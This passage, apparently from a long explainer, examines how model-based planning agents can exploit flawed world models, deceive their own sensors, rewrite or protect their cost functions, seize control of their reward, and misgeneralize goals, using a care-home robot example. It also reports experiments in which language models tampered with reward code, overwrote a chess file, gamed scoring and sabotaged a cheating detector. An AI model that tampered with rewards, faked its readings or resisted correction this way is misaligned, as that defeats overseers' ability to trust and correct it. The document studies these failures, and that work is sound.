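To see why, suppose the robot's policy sets two probabilities: that it plays music when the lounge is quiet, and that it starts a conversation when the lounge is noisy. In reality, raising the chance of music by one percentage point adds 2 points to the expected total, and raising the chance of conversation by the same amount adds 3. The world model predicts 3 points for music and 2 for conversation. If the robot raises the chance of conversation by one percentage point and lowers the chance of music by one, the real total rises by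 1 point but the predicted total falls by 1, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

Such a pair always exists unless the predicted effects are in the same proportion as the real ones, such as 4 and 6. The paper proves that if the proportions match throughout even a small region of policies, the two rankings must agree everywhere. An imperfect world model therefore can't be safe in one region and wrong elsewhere, at least by this strict standard. Limiting the agent to policies that are close to the best, or that rarely act at random, doesn't help, because those sets are still large enough to contain such a pair.

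The proof works for any two ways of valuing policies in such a setting. If the world model stays fixed and the reward changes, the result is Skalse and colleagues' 2022 theorem about hackable rewards. The paper also proves that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, though some cases of reward hacking can't be restated as model exploitation.

The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many states and actions, which excludes a robot arm that can move by any amount. The paper leaves open what happens when an agent picks from a finite list of policies. The most important limit is that a reversal may be so small or so rare that nobody would care about it. The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair of policies exists, but an agent may never choose the worse one.

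### How far ahead can the agent safely plan?

To set the trivial cases aside, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the world model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ be the world model's error over a single step, meaning the largest amount by which it misjudges the probability of anything that could happen next, in any state and after any action. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the agent's effective horizon is at most

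H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100.

With a tolerance of 1, which is the most the agent can earn in a single step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so making the world model a hundred times more accurate lets the agent plan only about nine times as far. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, used a discount factor of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. If its rewards were between 0 and 1, it would need an error below about 0.000009 for the same guarantee.

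A simple case shows where these numbers come from. Suppose tea puts the residents in a good mood that earns 1 point per step and never ends. Over an effective horizon of 11 steps, that mood is worth 11 points. The world model wrongly predicts a 1% chance at each step that the mood will end for good, so its estimate for tea is 11/(1 + 10 × 0.01) = 10 points. Now suppose music produces the same mood and really does carry that 1% risk, but the world model predicts no risk. Tea is then worth 1 point more than music, but the world model rates it 1 point lower. Over a horizon of 101 steps, the same 1% errors would widen both gaps to 50.5 points, half of the most the agent could earn.

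The square root makes the formula look stricter than it is, because the tolerance stays at 1 point while the amount at stake grows. If a designer instead tolerated reversals of up to a tenth of the most the agent could earn, the same calculation would allow 12 steps with an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 with an error of 0.0001.

The formula also gives a worst-case bound. In two of the paper's small examples with an effective horizon of 10, it allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5 points, but the largest that occurred were 0.66 and 4.35. So a planner that exceeds its safe horizon hasn't necessarily gone wrong. In practice, finding δ is the greater difficulty, because it depends on the worst prediction in any state, and no one can check every state of a care home.

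### What recent measurements show

The theory can't predict how often exploitation happens in practice, so researchers have begun to measure it. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) compares the problem to fooling an image classifier. A planner adjusts its actions until the world model predicts success, much as a program can adjust a picture until a face detector detects a face that isn't there.

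Researchers tested 13 combinations of a published world model, a task and a search method, carrying out the current plan in the real test environment after every round of search. In one task, the agent has to go through a door between two rooms. Using the cross-entropy method with a world model called DINO-WM, it succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the plans kept scoring better in the simulation. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan in the same search had solved. Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems in this way, and the other six lost at most 8%.

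The world model's predictions gave almost no warning that a plan would fail. Tian and colleagues measured how well different scores separated failing plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on the two-room task and 0.55 on a task with a robot arm and a cube. Other scores based on the predictions reached at most 0.63. This makes sense because the search had chosen every plan for its convincing predicted ending.

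On the two-room task, the world model was weak because some position labels in its training data disagreed with the pictures. After fine-tuning on corrected labels, the success rate rose to 82%.

A planner can fail because its world model predicts wrongly or because its cost function is poor, and someone watching it fail may not be able to tell which. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, separated the two faults by carrying out the plans a search had considered and scoring each one on both its predicted result and its real one. In a maze task, scoring the real results removed nearly all of the bad choices, so the world model was mainly at fault. It hardly helped in a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block. The fault there was mostly in the cost function, which measured the distance between compressed descriptions of two images.

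Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*, looked for errors that a world model makes about actions close to recorded ones. They took a recorded action, treated its result as the goal, and searched for a slightly different action that the world model rated as closer to that goal. They found such actions in all four simulated environments. When they carried these actions out, the results were on average farther from the goal than the recorded action's. No other action could have done better, since the recorded one reaches the goal by definition, so the world model was wrong to prefer them. They also found whole plans that the world model scored well but that had poor physical results.

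Training the world model to avoid these false preferences helped. On a strict version of the two-room task, one model's success rate rose from 82% to 95.8%, although most of the other gains were smaller. Longer plans remained difficult. A model without this training had to push the T-shaped block using a single plan with no corrections, and it succeeded 76.6% of the time with 25-step plans and 19.2% with 50-step plans. Prediction errors probably explain only part of this drop, because the goals were also farther away. All these tests took place in simulators, so they don't show how large the effect is on physical robots.

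An agent that operates a computer could also use a world model as a safety check, to predict what a command will do before running it. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two world models built for such predictions, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, on 700 short programs designed to be hard to predict.

| Prediction | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
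|---|---|---|
| Exit code, which reports success or failure | 91% correct | 77% correct |
| Exact output | 48% correct | 23% correct |
| Exit code of programs that ended normally | 97% correct | 88% correct |
| Exit code of programs that ran out of time or memory | 49% correct | 1% correct |

Both models tended to predict success, and in 95% of cases they underestimated how long a program would run. This bias is dangerous in a safety check, because the check is most likely to fail on the commands it is meant to stop. However, the test measures performance near the worst case, and ordinary commands are easier. Imgrund and colleagues also knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a model.

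### Is a wrong prediction as bad as a wrong goal?

Some people in the AI safety debate reply that prediction errors make an agent incompetent but don't give it a bad goal. Humans also act on imperfect pictures of the world, and their mistakes don't change what they want. On this view, errors in the world model and the search are inevitable, but they don't steadily push the agent towards any particular wrong end.

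When the plans in the two-room task failed, the agent simply ended up in the wrong place. Replanning corrects many mistakes. In Zhang and Li's maze task, success rose from 77.1% with a single plan to 91.0% when the agent looked again and replanned. Yin and colleagues tested an improved search that raised success in all nine combinations of model and task. Zhang and Li found that a larger search raised success on a two-room task from 16.0% to 64.6% with a separately trained version of DINO-WM. More search therefore doesn't always mean more exploitation. Whether it helps or hurts depends on which errors a particular world model has.

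A correct cost function makes such recovery possible. Suppose the robot wrongly predicts that the residents will love a singalong. They sit in bored silence, the cost function gives the hour a bad score, and the robot can correct its world model and make tea instead. More experience can't repair a wrong cost function, though. A robot that counted smiles and gave people a sedative would see exactly the result it had predicted, so it would have nothing to correct.

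But the robot can learn from its mistake only if the mistake is reversible. The broken hip is just as bad for the resident whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave it no weight. Imgrund and colleagues give a similar example, in which a command meant to clear temporary files deletes system programs because the world model wrongly assumed a certain setting existed. Replanning afterwards can't undo either kind of damage.

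To recover, an agent must also keep learning or planning. The Doom controller did neither after training. Its attempts to put out fireballs had become habits, and it would have repeated them however often they failed. Such an agent could appear to have a strange goal of its own.

The distinction becomes even less useful when the errors concern people. Suppose the robot's cost function gives great weight to distress, but its world model fails to predict distress in residents who suffer quietly. The robot will choose the same plans as one whose cost function excludes those residents. If the robot also fails to perceive their distress, it will never observe that its predictions were wrong, and it will keep hurting them.

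## Would the agent deceive its own sensors or rewrite its own cost function?

A robot may fail to notice distress by mistake, but a capable planner might also distort its own readings on purpose if that lowered the value of its cost function. Suppose the care-home robot finds a tablet in the lounge, fills the screen with photographs of smiling faces and holds it in front of its camera. In an hour the camera records 60 smiles and the robot uses 1 unit of energy, but none of the residents smile.

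Whether the robot does this depends on what its cost function measures. If the world model predicts camera images and the cost function counts the smiles in them, the plan has a cost of 2 × 1 − 60 = −58, lower than the sedative's −36. If the world model predicts the state of the room and the cost function counts smiles on the residents' faces, the same plan has a cost of 2 × 1 − 0 = +2, which is worse than idling. This second robot leaves the tablet alone but still chooses the sedative, because the drug makes the residents smile.

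Wireheading means improving a measured score by interfering with the measurement or the scoring rule. The name goes back to a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats could press a bar to send current through a wire into their brains' reward centers. The rats kept pressing and neglected to eat.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines which kinds of agent would fool themselves if they could. It describes a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses, which the agent can program to show itself anything. The agents studied were ideal planners with unlimited computing power, and they differed mainly in what they were designed to maximize.

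An agent that seeks reward programs the box to show the maximum reward. An agent that seeks a goal, and judges success by its observations, programs it to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly programs it to produce something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because the box hides a complicated world behind a simple program that the agent itself wrote.

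The reward-seeking agent doesn't even need to be certain that the box exists. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let p be the probability that there is a box, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

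p > 1 / (2 − r).

The agent has to be two-thirds sure if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91% sure if it earns 0.9. A little exploration could resolve its uncertainty.

Ring and Orseau then allowed the environment to change the agent's program. In a simple case where the only other program earns nothing, an agent with a delusion box gets the full reward for exactly as long as its own program survives, so its best behavior is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is survival. Unlike a human drug user, this agent can still think clearly and see the rest of the world, because it only has to fake the reward. If the care-home robot had one camera for counting smiles and another for finding its way around, it could hold the tablet in front of the first and use the second to watch for nurses who might take the tablet away.

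### Scoring the world instead of the camera

Daniel Dewey, another AI researcher, also argued in 2011 that agents trained on reward would alter their surroundings to get it, whether or not this served their designers' goals. He proposed agents that instead learn from evidence which outcomes to value.

Bill Hibbard, who had earlier proposed building machines to pursue human happiness, describes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) an agent that learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes the score of an outcome from that model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. His satisfaction depends on what he believes about the dogs rather than on what he can see, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them.

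Hibbard tested the idea on a small artificial world with three on-off variables. They usually follow a repeating pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them breaks it. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also replace what it sees with values it chooses. Hibbard proves that an agent that has learned the right model won't do this, because it would soon lose track of the pattern and guess worse. But in a perfectly predictable world, the agent would lose nothing by replacing what it sees once it had learned the rules. Hibbard also gives only two such examples and no general proof that agents of this kind never deceive themselves.

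### Which rule judges the future?

An agent that senses the room accurately could still change how it scores what it senses. Suppose the robot can edit its own cost function and is considering a new rule that returns −1000 every hour, whatever happens.

If the robot minimizes whatever its future cost module outputs, it installs the new rule, because no activity in the care home scores as low as −1000 under the present one. If it judges the future by its present rule, it declines. The new rule would rate every activity at −1000, so its future self would have no reason to do anything and would stand idle. The present rule rates idling at −4, which is worse than the −9 it gives to telling jokes.

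Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove general versions of both results in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). Their example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and discovers that the interface also accepts commands. An agent that judges outcomes by the rule it will have in the future can type a command that makes its score 1 forever. It then has no reason to play well, only to stop anyone from changing the rule back. An agent that judges outcomes by its present rule, and foresees how an edit would change its later choices, refuses to type the command because its future self would stop trying to win. A third kind of agent judges by its present rule but doesn't foresee those effects, so it is indifferent to edits and might ruin itself by accident.

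People often judge by their present values too. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard explains that he avoids becoming addicted to methamphetamine because he can predict that addiction would make him stop caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

Judging by the present rule doesn't protect the sensors. As Everitt and colleagues point out, their chess program might leave its scoring rule alone and instead tamper with the program that tells it who won. The designers of the care-home robot therefore have two separate choices to make, and its best plan depends on both:

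| | Future rule judges | Present rule judges |
|---|---|---|
| Cost function reads camera images | Install the new rule (−1000) | Hold up the tablet (−58) |
| Cost function reads the room | Install the new rule (−1000) | Use the sedative (−36) |

A planner that applies a written cost function to simulated states uses its current function, even for states in which that function has been rewritten. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, instead scores states with a learned prediction of future reward. This is harmless in chess because no legal move changes how the computer records the result. But if a robot learned to predict reward in a world where it could edit its own scores, an accurate prediction would favor editing them. LeCun's critic could create a similar motive because it learns to predict the numbers that the intrinsic cost module outputs.

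### Protecting a faulty rule

The calculation that keeps the robot from installing the −1000 rule also gives it a reason to protect its present rule. Suppose the designers notice that the robot tells too many jokes and plan to make it count minutes of conversation instead. Under the new rule, it would serve tea. The present rule assigns tea a cost of −8 and jokes a cost of −9, so by that rule the correction makes every hour 1 point worse. If the robot has already found the sedative, the loss is 28 points an hour. The robot may therefore lose more from a correction when the fault is more serious.

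*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a simple grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the agent's initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the rule. Two other squares let the agent switch the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

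A standard reward-seeking agent uses the switches to make both kinds of object valuable, then collects them all. Another agent judges outcomes by its current reward rule and predicts how changing that rule would affect its later choices. It gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the switches, which keeps the rule from being changed even though the rule is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present rule will control all its future actions, even though the rule may change. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or seek the switches. It passes the user while working, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good rule from an accident, so designers have to decide which danger worries them more.

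These results assume that a rule affects the world only through the agent's actions, which is false if people can read the rule. A robot might then install a kinder-looking rule to persuade inspectors that it will cooperate, even though it judges the edit entirely by its current rule.

### Where does the state come from?

Scoring the room instead of the camera image does not fully solve the tablet problem, because the robot has to infer the state of the room from its sensors. If its designers trained the world model to predict the perception system's next output, and the tablet fools that system, an accurate world model will predict 60 smiling residents. The plan's cost is then −58 again, even though the designers wrote the cost function to score states. To get the right answer, the model has to distinguish a face in the room from a picture of a face close to the lens.

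V-JEPA 2-AC controls a robot arm by scoring its predicted camera view against a goal photograph. If the arm could hold that photograph up to the camera, and its world model could predict the result, this action would get a nearly perfect score even if the task were left undone. The published system had no training in such tricks, and its tasks gave it no such photograph to pick up.

In a second grid world, Everitt and colleagues let the agent add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. If the agent's reward depends on the diamonds it sees in the goal area, it fills its view with fakes and walks to that area. If the reward depends on what the agent believes about the real diamonds, the fakes don't increase it. The agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps its model predict future observations.

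A resident's happiness may leave no such trace. A world model that learns by predicting observations only needs to represent what future observations could reveal. If a lonely resident always behaves like a contented one, the model can predict every image perfectly without representing whether the resident is happy. Even when behavior reveals the difference, the model may spread that information across thousands of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

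Hibbard recognized a version of this difficulty. Because designers can't know in advance what a learned model will contain, they have to describe what they care about and let the agent match the description to something in its model. For example, a designer might ask for John Smith to be healthy and supply photographs of him, and the agent would have to find both John Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard was optimistic that designers could write good enough descriptions, but he acknowledged that a description might match nothing, or more than one thing.

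A cost function that matches the model's representations at first can also stop matching them after further training. Suppose a model represents 90% confidence that a resident is happy as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After more training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A cost function that still treated the first number as the probability that she is happy would now reward making her unhappy. Designers can prevent this by updating the cost function each time the model changes. They can also freeze the model, but then the robot can't learn from its mistakes.

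Designers could also score the agent's whole history of actions and observations. This score could penalize any hour in which the robot held something in front of its camera. In principle, designers could rule out tampering by rewarding only one exact sequence of actions known to do the job. But as Everitt and colleagues note, anyone who knew that sequence could program it directly, and a planner is useful because it finds plans its designers didn't know.

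### Would an advanced agent intervene in its own reward?

So far the robot's designers have written its cost function, but other agents have to infer what people want from their rewards. Suppose the nurses rate the robot from 0 to 10 each evening, and the robot reads the rating from a screen with its camera. The goal might be to give the residents a good day, or just for the camera to read a high number. Every rating the robot has received fits both explanations.

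Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that no observation can refute the second explanation, because a reward always arrives as a message. But the robot can test the first explanation by holding up a card with a 10 on it. If it receives a reward of 10 after a bad day, the reward depends on the number rather than on how the day went.

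The argument that advanced agents would take control of their rewards rests on six assumptions. The first two are that the agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do, and that it rationally weighs the benefits and drawbacks of learning more. The third is that it has no strong built-in bias towards believing that its reward depends on what its designers intended, rather than on the reward signal itself. The fourth is that it would lose little by testing which explanation is right. The fifth is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The last is that an advanced agent will probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

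The assumption about actions fails for a simple system that can do only a few things. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that internet access could change this by giving an advanced agent many complicated actions to choose from.

An agent that fakes its reward can be dangerous even if it only wants to look at a card, because it has a reason to keep the card safe. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter explain that the agent could always use more energy to make its control of the camera a little more secure. The care-home robot with the tablet has the same motive. Suppose it plans ten years ahead without discounting, and predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will take the tablet immediately and leave it telling jokes at −9 an hour. Removing that risk is worth 0.001 × 49 × 87,600 hours, or about 4,300 points. Under its cost function,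 the robot should be willing to use over 2,100 units of energy to do so, enough for a thousand hours of tea. A more powerful agent with a longer horizon could compete with people for everything they need.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen later used the argument to put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if human-level AI arrives by 2070, based on estimates he considered optimistic. He gave only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent would violate at least one of the six assumptions if its builders took no care to avoid them.

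The main objection is that agents trained with reward need not pursue it as a goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Alex Turner argues against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, and regrets spending thousands of hours on theorems because of it. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, much as praise might strengthen a child's habit of sharing without making the child want praise above all else. An online reply to Cohen gives the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than meditation but refuses them because he predicts that they would turn him away from what he values.

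Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then do more of it. An agent that succeeds in a wide range of settings must therefore be able to pursue reward deliberately, and he expects it to find that this works elsewhere too. He also rejects the comparison with people, who have inborn instincts as well as learned habits.

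The video-game example shows that a capable agent can pursue reward when a task calls for it. The monk example shows that such an agent wouldn't necessarily abandon everything else for reward. There is less room for dispute about an explicit planner. If its search picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, and its world model correctly predicts that tampering brings the most reward, then it tampers. Cohen's worry is limited to agents that plan for reward. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction.

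### Tampering in experiments

Most experiments on tampering use language models, which do not plan with a written cost function. These experiments still test whether training an agent on scores can lead it to interfere with the scoring.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattery and moving on to altering a checklist. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training on milder cheating had therefore led the model, though very rarely, to edit its reward without being trained to do so.

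Newer models have tampered without such a curriculum. In 2025 Palisade Research told several models to win a game against a strong chess engine. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes overwrote the file that stored the position of the pieces. This changed the position used to determine the winner but left the rule for winning alone, which is very close to the trick that Everitt and colleagues had warned of in 2016.

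METR, which evaluates AI models, found much higher rates in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On a set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts. One task was to make a program run faster. The model searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer as its own, and disabled the step that made the timer accurate. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the rates differed because the research tasks let the model see the whole scoring function. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation had mainly been trying to learn how OpenAI would score them.

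These models interfered with the scores of particular tasks, and there is no sign that they planned to keep their scores high for years. But learning to tamper can affect more than the task at hand. In November 2025 Anthropic described a model that was trained on text about ways to cheat on programming tests, and then on tests where those methods worked. One method was to end the test program early with a code that reports success, so that the tests never ran. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated situations. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider bad behavior, although the model continued to cheat.

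## How can an agent's goals drift when its cost function never changes?

LeCun's rule for preventing drift towards bad behavior is that nothing may alter the intrinsic cost, whether the agent's own learning or a change from outside. If engineers could enforce this, the care-home robot would never install the rule that returns −1000 every hour, and its basic drives would be the same after ten years as on the day it arrived.

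The robot's behavior could still change a great deal, because the intrinsic cost is only one of the things that determine its actions. The intrinsic cost rates whatever state the world model describes, and the world model keeps learning. The critic estimates the costs beyond the planning horizon, the configurator sets how much each drive counts, and habitual actions don't use the cost function at all.

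### What the critic learns from past costs

The critic has no access to the formula for the intrinsic cost, so it learns from examples of the formula's output. In LeCun's simplest version, training reduces the squared error between the critic's output for a state sₜ and the intrinsic cost k steps later:

(IC(sₜ₊ₖ) − TC(sₜ))².

Many different critics can fit the same records. Suppose the robot's critic predicts the evening's cost from two things: whether the residents talked that afternoon, and whether there were tea cups on the tables. Evenings after tea cost 6 points less than other evenings. On every afternoon so far, the robot has recorded both talk and cups or neither. A critic that adds up a weight for each then fits the records perfectly whenever

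w(talk) + w(cups) = −6.

A critic with weights of −6 for conversation and 0 for cups gives credit only for conversation, as the designers hoped. With weights of 0 and −6 it gives credit only for cups, and with −3 and −3 it credits both equally. These critics give different ratings only when the search proposes something new, such as laying out cups in an empty lounge, which they rate at 0, −6 and −3. So the designers can't tell from the records which critic is right. The learning method determines which one the agent learns, and it may favor cups because they are easier to recognize than a good conversation.

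In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes an AI that loses reward for lying and may learn to avoid lying, or only to avoid getting caught. He adds that an agent can credit the wrong cause because the right one is missing from its world model. If a robot learns to recognize cups before conversations, it will at first have to credit the cups for a reward that a conversation caused.

LeCun also allows an agent to learn part of its critic by watching an expert and inferring the expert's goals. If the nurses always clear the tables at half past three because their shift is ending, the robot might infer that short teas are better than long ones.

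These errors matter even in long plans. If every step costs the same, the critic supplies a share γⁿ of the estimated discounted cost, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps the agent simulates. With a discount factor of 0.99, that share is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100.

The critic is also least reliable when it scores inventive plans, the ones that make a planner useful, because they are by definition unlike anything in its training. Byrnes describes the critic as matching pieces of a new plan to old experiences. A critic that values cups would therefore give a high score to a plan to turn the dining room into a crockery warehouse.

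### When the learned value overrules the built-in reward

Byrnes's clearest example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* comes from people. He thinks the human brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, with built-in rewards for things like eating when hungry and a learned sense of which plans are good. A highly addictive drug would produce a strong built-in reward, but many people refuse to try it because their learned values include not becoming addicted.

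Some people go further by taking medication. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to an opioid may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. In Byrnes's view, they are essentially editing their own reward function to match their learned values. This seems admirable because people see it from the agent's side. The designer of the reward function would find it worrying, because it makes the agent's eventual goals much harder to predict.

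The example shows that a fixed reward needn't control behavior. An agent can turn down a reward because of a forecast, and can even disable part of its reward system so that the forecast continues to guide what it does. The example doesn't prove that the learned value is mistaken, though. Addiction can bring years of misery, so someone who refuses the drug may be predicting their future rewards quite accurately.

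Byrnes gives a more extreme example for artificial agents. Suppose the robot's intrinsic cost includes a term that adds 1,000 points whenever a resident is injured. Nobody has been hurt since the robot arrived, so the term has always returned 0. A critic trained on the robot's records so far would be the same without the term. An agent that judges its plans by such a critic has no reason to keep the term. If it understood its own code, it might delete the term to save the energy spent checking for injuries. If a resident was later injured, the robot's cost wouldn't rise and its critic would learn nothing from the injury.

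LeCun's design has some protection against this, even if the ban on changes fails. Within the planning horizon, the intrinsic cost rates the predicted states directly, so a predicted fall adds 1,000 points to a plan's cost. The agent also stores the costs of states it has only imagined, so the critic could learn about injuries from an imagined fall before a real one happened. Both protections need a world model that can predict falls, which a robot that has never recorded a fall may not have. A program like MuZero lacks even the first protection, because it scores its simulated futures only with learned predictions.

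The term can also become useless even if no one deletes it. If the critic has never learned about injuries, the robot will plan as though injuries beyond its planning horizon carried no penalty.

### A fixed rule with changing inputs

A cost function has to refer to something in the agent's model of the world. When an agent replaces its model, its original goal may have no clear meaning in the new ontology, the set of things and states that the new model can represent. The agent then has to give the goal a meaning before it can plan. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis.

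An ontological crisis is harder to fix than retraining that only reorders the numbers representing happiness. Designers can fix a reordering by reordering the cost function to match, but in an ontological crisis there may be several reasonable translations of the cost function that lead to different decisions.

Suppose the robot's first world model gives each resident a single number for contentment over the day, and the cost function rewards raising it. After more training, the world model represents mornings and evenings separately, because one resident with dementia is often cheerful at breakfast and frightened after dark. It predicts these results for two plans:

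| Plan | Morning contentment | Evening contentment |
|---|---|---|
| Outing | 10 | 1 |
| Quiet day | 6 | 4 |

If the robot translates "contentment" as the average of the two numbers, the outing wins by 5.5 to 5. If it uses the lower number, the quiet day wins by 4 to 1. Both translations agree with the old rule whenever morning and evening are the same, which is the only case the old model could represent, so the designers never had to choose between them.

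Byrnes compares this to a religious person who loses their faith and finds that the goal of getting into heaven no longer makes sense. He also gives the example of an AI whose goal is to do what a certain person wants. The AI at first assumes that the person's wishes are consistent, then learns enough psychology to see that they conflict and change with the situation. Byrnes warns that nobody can tell when a crisis will come. Even a long record of good behavior might give no warning. In one far-fetched example, an AI might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book, decide that everything has a mind, and stop valuing people more than rocks.

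The same difficulty came up in the discussion of Byrnes's critique, *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A commenter said that the intrinsic cost probably reads the world model's internal variables rather than raw video. Byrnes asked how an immutable module could keep reading variables that change as the world model learns. He also thought people would struggle to label such variables as good or bad, because they may encode both what is in a scene and how the agent is thinking about it. If a resident is physically comfortable but distressed, the right label could depend on whether the agent is thinking about the comfort or the distress.

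Another commenter proposed slowing down the rest of the agent's learning. On this view, even an immutable module learns, but very slowly, because it changes only when engineers release a new version. The world model's most abstract concepts could change almost as slowly, perhaps staying much the same for five years at a time, so that the cost function and the people checking it could keep up. Other networks might translate the world model's states into text that people can read. Slower change would make a sudden crisis less likely, but a robot that discovered a new sign of distress might have to wait years to form a concept of it.

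In LeCun's design, perception could also drift. Every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in perception or in the world model would alter the cost, and LeCun lists learning among the uses of these calculations. If engineers used them to train perception to lower the cost, perception would drift towards describing happier residents, whether or not anyone was happier. Training perception and the world model only to make accurate predictions would avoid this source of drift.

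### Subgoals and habits

The configurator can change the robot's priorities without changing any of its drives. Suppose frightening a resident normally adds 20 points to the robot's cost, and the configurator lowers the weight on empathy from 1 to 0.01 while the robot carries lunch trays. Frightening a resident now adds only 0.2 points. If each unit of energy adds 2 points, the robot would frighten a resident to save slightly more than a tenth of a unit. The empathy term is unchanged, but it has almost no effect until the configurator restores its weight.

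LeCun also wants the configurator to direct the critic toward subgoals, such as fetching the kettle on the way to making tea. An agent can keep pursuing a learned subgoal after it stops being useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a maze game in which an agent collects keys and earns a reward only when it uses one to open a chest. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In testing, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

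Habits can outlast their reasons in much the same way, because a policy that has learned to imitate the results of planning acts without evaluating the cost function. During a flu outbreak, for example, the robot might plan to serve tea in the residents' bedrooms so that they don't infect one another. After a few weeks, this becomes a habit that continues even when the outbreak ends, and the residents still drink their tea alone. The cost module still measures their loneliness, but this doesn't change what the robot does until it plans again or someone retrains the policy.

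Planning again may not be enough. LeCun suggests saving time by starting the search from the policy's actions. Gradient search often settles on a plan close to its starting point, so the robot may find a slightly better way to deliver tea to bedrooms and never evaluate a plan that opens the lounge.

### The agent that ignored the coin

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave an agent 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

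The researchers then tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. It rated the end of the level much higher than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference to its ratings.

Training had rewarded getting the coin, and the critic had learned to value the end wall, but the policy had learned to move right. The critic gave its highest rating to standing just to the left of the wall, so the researchers made a wall that the character could walk through. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped there, but this one walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

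In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training hadn't shown whether color or shape mattered, just as the robot's records hadn't shown whether cups or conversation did.

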